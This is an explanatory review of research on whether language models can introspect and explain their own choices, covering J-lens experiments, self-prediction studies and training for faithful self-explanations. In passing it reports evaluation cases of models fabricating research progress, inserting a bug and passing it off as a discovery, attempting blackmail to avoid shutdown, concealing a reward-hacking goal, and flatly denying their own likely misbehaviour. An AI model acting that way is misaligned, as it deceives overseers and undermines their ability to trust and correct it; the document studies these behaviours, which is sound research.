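A concept in the J-space is available for the model to report, but the model may still leave it out. In an experiment similar to the swapped photographs, the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When it had a clear preference, they wrote the opposite choice into its reply and let it continue. The model argued for the inserted choice in 88% of cases, but the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens just after that choice.

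The model could object. When the researchers inserted a factual error, or a choice that clearly didn't suit the person making it, the model argued for the inserted answer only 3% of the time. So its failure to object to the reversed preferences doesn't show that it missed the conflict. However, "BUT" doesn't show what the objection was or whether the model could have explained it.

The lens also showed suspicions and intentions that the models had not stated during Anthropic's safety tests. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. As the model read them, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The model's reply ignored the results and reported made-up research progress instead. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery.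 The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote about adding the bug, before its text contained any word related to deception.

Recognising a test can affect what a model does as well as what it says. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model described the scenario as a test in its written reasoning in 71% of runs, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After they removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model identified the test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

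Nanda points out that removing those vectors may only have made it harder for the model to write phrases like "this is a test". That alone could change how the model reasons, whatever it had recognised before it began writing. He still expects recognition to have some effect, because before the removal the model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

The lens also helps show whether a model is withholding a reason or has no access to it. The team examined a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it does so, the same kind of hidden goal as in the earlier example of extra verses in poems. As the model began to answer ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens. Neither appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal. Because reports draw on the J-space, this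 makes withholding more likely than a complete lack of access. But two words aren't an explanation, and the model might still have been unable to say how the goal affected a particular answer.

### Training a model to reflect

If a model's reasoning and its reports use the same representations, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with *counterfactual reflection training*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 thousands of tasks, interrupted it partway through each one and asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" While the model answered, its context included a sample of principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. They then trained the model to give the same answers without the principles.

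This training didn't include any examples of the model finishing a task honestly, and nobody asked it to reflect during the two tests that followed. In one, the model had to summarise its progress after the transcript showed it inventing a software bug. In the other, it played a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. The table shows average dishonesty, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active with training.

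| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, vectors removed | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the vectors reduced the difference between the models from 0.18 to 0.03, so those concepts seem to account for most of the improvement. On the second, removing them made both models more dishonest, but the difference fell only from 0.33 to 0.25.

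Nanda thinks several other theories could also have led someone to try this training, so its success is weak evidence for the J-space in particular. For example, thousands of reflections on honesty might make a model more honest however it represents concepts. The removal results on the first test are more specific evidence. The experiment also shows that training a model's statements about itself can change its behaviour. So if a model's self-reports match its behaviour better after such training, the behaviour may have changed to fit the reports.

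### How far to trust the lens

The main limitation of the lens is that it can only show concepts that have their own token. Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a model in text that it reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a researcher has to connect the two. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. If it shows "expert", "answer" and "wrong", a researcher can't tell whether the model represents the expert as wrong, or the answer as wrong and the expert as right.

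A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model can't report it. For example, swaps involving small numbers often failed. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a form that doesn't match the J-lens vectors for number words. The researchers also couldn't make sense of some readings.

The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, but Nanda and two colleagues outside the company reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to calculate the average. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, and one meaning "what does it mean" tended to appear when the model read an ambiguous sentence. Pushing activations away from such phrases made the model worse at working out the context. A model with an English vocabulary might do something similar, but the lens would miss it because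 no single token expresses it.

Nanda considers the lens useful for suggesting what a model may be representing, but less useful for confirming it. A reader who commented on his review tested the lens on a small Qwen model that followed hints without mentioning them. A detector based on the lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that used only the words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for success.

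The paper's title also suggests a link to global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the researchers kept little of the theory beyond what naturally goes along with being reportable. He also notes that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure, which the researchers acknowledge. The first objection matters more for consciousness than for self-report, because the swaps show that some representations affect a model's reports far more than others, whether or not they form a workspace.

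### Linking an explanation to the driver

The J-space experiments show which representations a report can use, but not whether a particular explanation used the one that drove the choice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets two conditions that help define a test for this. Changing the internal state must change the report, and the influence must pass through the model's activations rather than through text the model has already written.

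To test an explanation of a choice, researchers would need to intervene on the same feature twice. Suppose a model picks an answer that an expert recommended, then cites the expert when asked why. The researchers would weaken the model's representation of the recommendation before the model answers, to check that the answer changes. They would then restore the original answer and weaken the same representation only while the model writes its explanation. If the explanation used that representation, the model should cite the expert less often. Equally strong changes in random directions should have much less effect, and the model should still explain other things normally.

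Even then, the model might find the recommendation by rereading the prompt. The researchers would have to prevent this too, or use an influence that the prompt doesn't state, such as a preference learned in training. If weakening the representation changed the answer but not the explanation, the model could be giving the right reason without drawing on what drove its choice. Eftekharizadeh's interventions, which used a planted expert opinion of this kind, were inconclusive on this question in the three main models he tested.

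## Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Anyone who can question several models can test whether a model has privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks. This doesn't require changing a model's activations, which few people can do. The test compares a model's report about itself with an outsider's answer based on the same evidence, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people.

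The outsider can be another language model, or the same model answering a question about AI systems in general. Suppose a model predicts that it would drop a correct answer 30% of the time if a user objected, and it does so 28% of the time. This accuracy may reflect only common knowledge about assistants, rather than self-knowledge, if the model also gives 30% for AI assistants in general or if other models give about 30% for themselves.

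### Predicting a single answer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the comparison between a model's predictions of its own behaviour and another model's predictions of it. The researchers showed a model a prompt and asked about the answer it would give, for instance what the second character would be. They fine-tuned the model on correct answers to such questions about itself, then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On new questions, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions changed to match the new behaviour.

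However, models did not predict their own sycophancy better than outsiders did, and they failed when the question depended on a long answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes a study in which Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally suitable decision rules they would follow. The models did only slightly better than chance.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objects that the outsider was too different from the model it was predicting. GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because it learned from different data, not because Llama has special access to its own workings. A fairer test would use a near-copy of Llama as the outsider.

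Song and colleagues therefore compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure uses the probability the model gives to each sentence:

D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the second measure, M, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers in the same way. If a model has privileged access to its sentence probabilities, its M should match its own D better than it matches the D of a near-copy.

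On the sentence pairs where models disagreed, a model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as those of its near-copies and relatives, and only slightly better than those of unrelated models. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The models did understand the task, since they got most of the grammar questions right whether scored by their answers or by their probabilities. A regression that adjusted for how similar two models were found no extra match when the two were the same model. Song and colleagues got the same result when they asked which word should come next, even in random strings of words that had no right answer.

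However, the adjustment for similarity can miss real self-knowledge. Suppose a model's answers matched its own sentence probabilities perfectly. The answers would have a correlation of 1 with those probabilities, and their correlation with another model's probabilities would equal the similarity between the two models, say 0.8. Similarity would account for both figures, so the regression would find no added advantage for the model's own probabilities, even though its access to them was perfect. The low correlations within each model are therefore better evidence. They show that a model's answers about a sentence depend little on the probability it assigns to that sentence.

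Song and colleagues also allowed that larger, closed models might give different results, and they did not train any model to predict itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a reading that fits both studies: LLMs model themselves better than they model others because each has access to the abstractions it has learned, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing. Llama, for example, may predict the second character of its answer simply by starting to work out the answer.

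### Predicting a tendency

Users often want to know how a model tends to behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. These covered exam knowledge, sycophancy, demographic bias, exploiting a flawed scoring scheme, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, two behaviours of an airline booking agent, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They tested twelve model configurations from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

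Each evaluation had several conditions, which in the sycophancy test were academic subjects. For each subject, the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer after the user insisted on a different one. They then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. This score ignores the overall level, so a model that predicts 10%, 20% and 30% when the true rates are 40%, 50% and 60% scores a perfect 1. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B did this in the sycophancy test, predicting that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject.

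The table shows average correlations across models and evaluations.

| Information available | Whose behaviour the question was about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model's own | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model's own | 0.19 |
| The same rates, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | The original model's | 0.28 |
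| The exact test questions | The model's own | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, average of other models' answers | Each answering model's own | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped the models considerably, but they still scored less than a third of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Asking about the model itself instead of asking the general question did not help. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.10 in favour of the general question to 0.03 in favour of the self question.

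The figure of 0.35 overstates how well any one of the other models judges, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated only slightly better with the answering model's own behaviour (0.27) than with the behaviour of other models (0.25).

The six smaller models also predicted their own behaviour no better than one another's when given records of past behaviour. Besides the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers had each of the six read its own record and every other model's, and predict how the model in question would behave elsewhere. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour averaged 0.24 when models read their own records and 0.25 when they read the others'.

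These results are little evidence of self-knowledge where models all behave alike. On exam knowledge, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a particular model, so a good answer about models in general was also a good answer about any one of them. Much more of the variation was specific to particular models in the airline tests, which measured how often the agent made a change that the airline's policy forbade and how often it handed the customer to a human. On each measure, a model's predictions about itself had a correlation with its actual behavior 0.20 higher than its predictions about AI agents in general. But other models' averaged answers did better than its own on the first measure and about equally well on the second, and each correlation was based on just seven conditions.

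The answers also show signs of something specific to the model. After the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of the other models, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with its own behaviour. This remaining correlation could partly reflect skill at reading the questions, which would help in predicting any model.

A model could also reveal something about itself without reporting it. On exam questions used to develop the methods, models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with that behaviour at 0.41, and their predictions of other named models correlated with those models' behaviour at 0.21. The predictions about other models correlated better with the predicting model's own behaviour, at 0.28. Reading a question seems to start some of the processing involved in answering it and so influence the prediction, whichever model it is about.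 Models' advantage in predicting themselves on these questions largely disappeared in the final test, so the evidence is tentative.

### Flattery and scale

Asking a model about itself did change the rates it predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models were given the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves.

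Many of the low predictions were flat denials. In an experiment on wording, 72% of the models' predictions about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general. When asked about "you", models tended to state a policy, such as that they would not do it, whereas they answered the general question by estimating how often it happens. The shift therefore needn't involve deliberate deception, but a model's "I would not" is still poor evidence about what it will do. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question when nobody can measure the behaviour directly. They added the comparison of levels after seeing the test results, so it needs confirming.

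Larger models did not clearly know themselves better. On the four evaluations suitable for comparing them, the frontier models' predictions from a description were 0.02 better than the smaller models', with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which leaves room for a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, those with better exam results also tended to make better self-reports (correlation 0.48), but with so few entries, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance. Reasoning improved predictions from the exact questions for two of the three frontier models, but it improved their predictions about AI agents in general at least as much.

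### Training that moves the target

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach self-knowledge by fine-tuning four models on measurements of the models' own behaviour. They chose a quirk that varies widely between models, the tendency to answer "yes" whatever "yes" means. If a model endorses a behaviour 70% of the time when the endorsing answer is "yes", but only 50% of the time when it is "no", its gap is 20 percentage points. The models predicted their gaps in 40 categories of question left out of the training.

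| Model | Correlation with own gap before training | Correlation with own gap after training | Change in the gap itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

The training worked, but it also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. Llama's gap moved by 27 percentage points. Training Llama again on its new behaviour could move the gap again, so a developer would have to repeat the process until both the predictions and the behaviour stopped changing.

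Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model partly describes the model it used to be. On the most natural reading of their figures, this fits Qwen, whose predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85), but Llama's predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74).

The first column also raises doubt about the study's main conclusion. Gemma and Qwen predicted their gaps quite well before any training, and general knowledge of AI assistants doesn't obviously explain this, because the gaps have little in common across models. The researchers give no matching figures for an outside predictor, so it is hard to tell whether the two models knew something about themselves or the example questions revealed the answer.

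What the models learned didn't carry over to other kinds of self-prediction. Training on rates produced no consistent improvement when the models saw the exact questions from the nine evaluations. The researchers also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used. It raised Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its predictions of its tendencies from a description barely moved, from 0.18 to 0.19. Success at predicting a second character is therefore no sign that a model can forecast how often it will give in to a user. (For training aimed at explanations, see "Can training make self-explanations more accurate?")

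### Swapping explanations

Mayne and colleagues, whose prediction score appears in the first section, applied the outsider test to explanations and got more encouraging results. The explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But any sensible discussion of a patient's symptoms might help an observer, whoever wrote it.

To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They also chose observers from outside both families. The table gives the score as a percentage of the possible improvement, with differences calculated before rounding.

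| Model family | Own explanation | Outside model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were more useful than an outside model's in every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. Reasoning models might have had an unfair advantage, since they could consult their own reasoning text when writing explanations. The Gemma models had no such text and still did better than the outside model, though by the smallest margin.

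Mayne and colleagues argue that the difference comes from self-knowledge that outside explanations cannot replicate. Their table also shows that outside explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit of the model's own, depending on the family. The outside models came from other families, so the objection that Song and colleagues made to the earlier test applies here too. A near-copy of the model might have written an equally useful explanation.

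The gain also varied widely by topic. Explanations achieved 42.8% of the possible improvement on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. The models' inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%, while its explanations achieved 35.6%.

Explanations that led all five observers to the wrong prediction were most common in the smallest models, at 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B. The rates for leading models were lower but still substantial, such as 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. An observer reading a single explanation has no obvious way to tell whether it is misleading.

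### Confident readers

In those experiments, other language models read the explanations, and people may learn less from them. Besides using language-model judges, Hong and Roth recruited 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

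Some of that confidence may have come from seeing the same question twice. But it's worrying that confidence rose so much when accuracy improved so little. The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the new question. At other times, a persuasive detail misled them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't determine the model's answer.

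The accuracy gain was also uneven, at 6 percentage points when the altered question included extra facts and close to zero when a language model had written the new question freely. Hong and Roth caution that their study was small.

### Edits that flip an answer

A model can also explain its answer by showing what would change it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each model had to classify a text, edit it as little as possible to reverse its own answer, then classify the edited version. For example, a model that calls a film review positive might replace "wonderful" with "dreadful". The edit succeeds if the model then calls the review negative.

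Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Success rates were about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size. Larger models also more often edited the words that human annotators had marked as important.

This result shows that larger models are better at finding words that matter to their answers, but not that they do so by introspection. Almost any competent model would call a review negative after "wonderful" became "dreadful", so a model could choose that edit without special knowledge of itself. The study's main results include no edits by outside models, so they can't show whether a model is better at reversing its own answers than another model would be at reversing them.

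In one comparison within the study, an extra step made the models' explanations look better but fit their actual behaviour less well. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to what humans had marked, but they reversed the answer less often.

The increase with size doesn't contradict the flat result in *Strangers to Themselves*. Kalyvas and colleagues started with models of 1 billion parameters, some of which may have been too weak for the task. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models, but found no clear trend among the proprietary models. Blandfort and Pawar tested fewer models, including some as capable as Llama 3.3 70B, so their range may have started where the improvement levels off.

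### Explaining one decision and forecasting a rate

The two largest studies reach opposite conclusions about self-knowledge, but their measurements differ less than their conclusions do. Mayne and colleagues found that outside explanations gave most of the benefit of a model's own. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's predictions fit other models almost as well as they fit the model itself. In both studies, the model had at most a small advantage over outside sources. They disagree about whether that advantage is real and where it comes from.

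Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. When a model explains why it diagnosed heart disease, the patient's details are in its input, and processing them again can activate the same associations that led to the diagnosis. When it forecasts how often it will give in to users on law questions, it has no such source, because the rate depends on what it would do across many conversations, and no single forward pass contains them all. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that this is why training on single answers works so well but transfers so poorly.

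The difference in tasks can't explain everything. In *Strangers to Themselves*, when models saw the exact questions, they predicted their behaviour one question at a time, much as they would explain a single decision. They still did no better than when asked about AI agents in general. The kind of behaviour may also matter. It's easy to see why models would deny that they would lie or misuse a tool, but not why they would misstate how they weigh a patient's blood pressure.

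Even if a model explains its own choices better than an outsider does, it may not be using introspection. Suppose a model has learned to treat chest pain during exercise as an especially important sign of heart disease. It would rely on that sign when making a diagnosis, and would probably emphasise it when explaining any diagnosis, including someone else's. An observer who read the model's explanation would then predict its next diagnosis better than one who had read an outsider's. The explanation would also be faithful, because the sign did drive the diagnosis, even though the model had not examined how it reached that answer.

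Such an advantage might still meet the reliability standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. It would not meet the stricter standard that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set, because the model would not be representing anything about its own internal state.

A further swap could help separate the two accounts. Researchers would give a model a diagnosis that matches its own, tell it that a different model made it, and ask it to explain that model's reasons. They would then test how well observers could predict the first model's answers from that explanation. If observers predicted those answers as well as they do from the model's explanation of itself, the advantage would come from what the model has learned about heart disease, not from any special access to its own decision.

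## Can training make self-explanations more accurate?

To train a model to explain its choices, developers need examples of correct explanations, which nobody can write just by reading the choices. A model trained on explanations that only sound right would learn what people find plausible, which is probably how Claude 3.5 Haiku came to describe carrying the one. Researchers therefore have to experiment on the model to find out what drove each choice. Their findings apply only to that model, because a phrase that changes one model's answer may not affect another's. The findings can also go out of date, because further training changes the model.

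*Self-Interpretability* made GPT-4o's reports more accurate by training it on correct ones. The researchers had trained the preferences into the model themselves, so they avoided most of the work of finding out what drove its choices. For behaviour that nobody deliberately trained in, researchers have tried measuring a model's internals, editing prompts one phrase at a time, and having an AI agent search for causes.

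### Answers from inside the model

Li and colleagues trained models to predict the results of three kinds of measurement. The first measured what kind of text a feature, which is a direction in the model's activations, responds to. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a correct description is "city names". The second measured whether the model's answer to "Paris is the capital of" changed, for example from "France" to "Italy", when the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The third measured how the model answered multiple-choice questions after the researchers removed hints such as "Hint: A".

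Only the last two measurements identify drivers, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

The table shows how often each model correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change and what the new answer would be.

| Model making the prediction | Activations replaced | Hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the results | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same results | 54.1% | 58.1% |
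| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues take Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence of privileged access, but their results for features suggest that having similar activations matters more than being the same model. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, its own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B's. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the target, scored 77.0, and a version of the target trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first matched its activations to the target's. The two tests of drivers didn't include a near-copy of Qwen, so they can't show whether one would have done as well as Qwen itself.

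Similarity also reduced the amount of training data needed. Trained on 0.8% of the available features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower. This matters because producing each correct answer takes an experiment or other analysis.

The reference descriptions used for scoring can also be wrong. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 descriptions that had scored zero and attributed about 44% of the zeros to poor reference descriptions and about 28% to mistakes by the trained model. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its reference description was about technical computing terms, but the trained model correctly described it as responding to phrases that draw a contrast.

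### Rewarding the right mentions

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) identified what drove a model's choice by adding a word or phrase to the prompt. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether the motive is being helpful or taking credit. If the model first chooses being helpful but switches to taking credit when the prompt reads "Jordan secretly stayed late", the word "secretly" drove the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

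For each prompt with an addition, let *I* be 1 if the addition changed the answer and 0 if it didn't. Let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the addition and 0 if it doesn't. The training reward is

reward = 1 if M = I, otherwise 0

The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training made the ones with higher rewards more likely. An explanation's reward was reduced if it left out an addition that mattered or cited one that didn't.

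To score a model over a whole set of prompts, the researchers used *Phi-CCT*, the correlation between *I* and *M*. With *a* for changed answers whose explanations mention the addition, *b* for changed answers whose explanations don't, and *c* and *d* for the same two groups among unchanged answers, it is

Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Suppose an addition changes 100 answers and leaves another 100 unchanged, and the model mentions it in 80 explanations of the changed answers and 20 of the unchanged ones. Phi-CCT is (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) ÷ 10,000, or 0.6. A model that mentioned every addition would have a perfect disclosure rate, but its Phi-CCT would count as zero because its mentions wouldn't help distinguish additions that changed the answer from those that didn't.

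Scores started near zero. The table shows them after training.

| What the researchers added | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A random word, such as an adverb | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| A hint from the user, such as a teacher's opinion | 0.664 | 0.607 |

On sets of questions left out of the training, scores reached 0.691.

The team also used examples to train separate copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. When the additions were random words, the correlation between these answers and the truth reached 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. But when the researchers asked the same copies to explain their choices, they often gave generic explanations and didn't mention the words that had influenced them. Training a model to recognise an influence when asked about it apparently doesn't teach it to mention that influence in its explanations.

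In the tests with user hints, the paper reports the same scores for this training as for the rewarded explanations (0.664 and 0.607), and the same best score on new questions (0.691). Three exact matches would be a surprising coincidence, so some of these figures may be copying errors.

Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether training made the models worse at answering the questions. Explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the addition. The researchers found no sign that models were copying large parts of the prompt to be sure of mentioning it. But the reward checks only one word or phrase, so a model could mention "secretly" at the right times and invent the rest of its explanation without losing any reward.

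### Searching for causes nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts and then investigates what caused it. In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

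Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With max at 10 and min at 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and got it wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The misleading names evidently caused the mistake, because when CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses was wrong. With the names "upper" and "lower", about 57% were wrong. Even with a comment in the code explaining what the inputs did, Gemma was wrong about 73% of the time.

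CHIVE also found a case much like the stockings experiment. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

In each investigation, one language model flags the odd behaviour, and an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and collecting new responses each time. A separate judge then reviews the evidence. The whole process costs about one or two dollars. The agent also writes an explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues don't assume it is correct, so they score models only on the measured effects of the edits. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves it by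 at most 15. The agent chose every edit because it seemed promising, so the edits that had no effect also sound plausible.

The researchers trained two models on these results. Qwen3-8B learned from investigations by Claude Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from investigations it had carried out on itself. After giving a response, the model had to answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether renaming the inputs would have changed its description of the range. Each model trained on roughly 40,000 of these questions.

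The team then tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. The table shows how often each model, before and after training, answered that removing the hint would change its answer.

| Model and hint | When the hint had mattered | When it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
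| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the smaller model answered yes to almost everything. It learned to tell cases apart, though much less well with exam hints. The larger model almost always answered no before training, and afterward it still missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer.

### Self-knowledge or a good outsider's guess

A model could improve on all these tests by learning general facts, such as that models tend to follow a professor's opinion or are easily misled by names in code. CHIVE's results support this interpretation. On new investigations, both trained models scored within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, where 0.5 is chance. Opus had no training on the models in question and only read the same transcripts. When the researchers restored the cases they had filtered out, many of which had vague causes, the trained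 models scored slightly higher than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on equal amounts of data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did, so neither had an advantage in explaining itself.

Li and colleagues had found a large advantage with the same two models when the question was whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that such advantages may be fragile, and point out that *Looking Inward* found none when it asked about hints. They also suggest that models have to learn their general tendencies before any private information can help, which takes more data when the behaviour is varied. Answer length may also matter, since Li and colleagues asked about single letters and CHIVE asks about whole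 responses, which are harder to work out in advance.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a bigger advantage. Its researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate role, the *observer*, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. They trained the observer on questions, some made with CHIVE's method, whose answers they could check against the assistant's responses. They then tested it on five kinds of behaviour it hadn't been trained on, such as giving in to a user's opinion, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The observer's average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models from other families trained on the same data.

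That comparison probably exaggerates the observer's advantage. Another outside model, which read the transcripts but had no training on this data, scored 0.828. This was so much better than the trained outsiders that they must have done poorly for reasons other than lacking access to Qwen's internals. The observer's 0.079 lead over the best outsider may still reflect some privileged access. But the researchers did not try a near-copy of Qwen, and they acknowledge that the observer may just have learned a good model of the assistant's behaviour.

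### From answering yes or no to explaining

What a model learns from one kind of question often doesn't carry over to another. Blandfort and Pawar found this when they trained models to predict their own tendencies, and Cheah and colleagues found it with their two kinds of addition, random words and hints from users. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.178 on hints. Training on hints didn't help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The CHIVE and observer results are more encouraging because both kinds of training improved performance on tests they hadn't targeted. The variety of the training questions may explain this, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

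However, the questions in those tests were about a specific edit or behaviour. A user who asks "why did you do that?" usually doesn't have a cause in mind, so the model has to find one. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to write full explanations, using the reports from CHIVE's investigations. They then asked the models to explain their answers to prompts containing hints. An explanation counted as correct if it cited the hint when the hint had mattered and didn't cite it otherwise.

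Training raised the accuracy of self-explanations from 59% to 68% for Qwen3.5-397B but didn't improve it for Qwen3-8B. The smaller model learned to cite users' opinions, but it did so about as often when the opinion hadn't mattered (82% of cases) as when it had (84%). A test that measured only disclosure would have shown a large improvement.

The researchers also gave the explanations to other language models and asked them to predict the effects of edits to the prompt. The trained models' explanations improved weaker readers' predictions but made the strongest readers less accurate than they had been with the transcript alone. The trained models had learned to write like investigators, often naming specific edits that would supposedly change the behaviour, but many of these claims were wrong.

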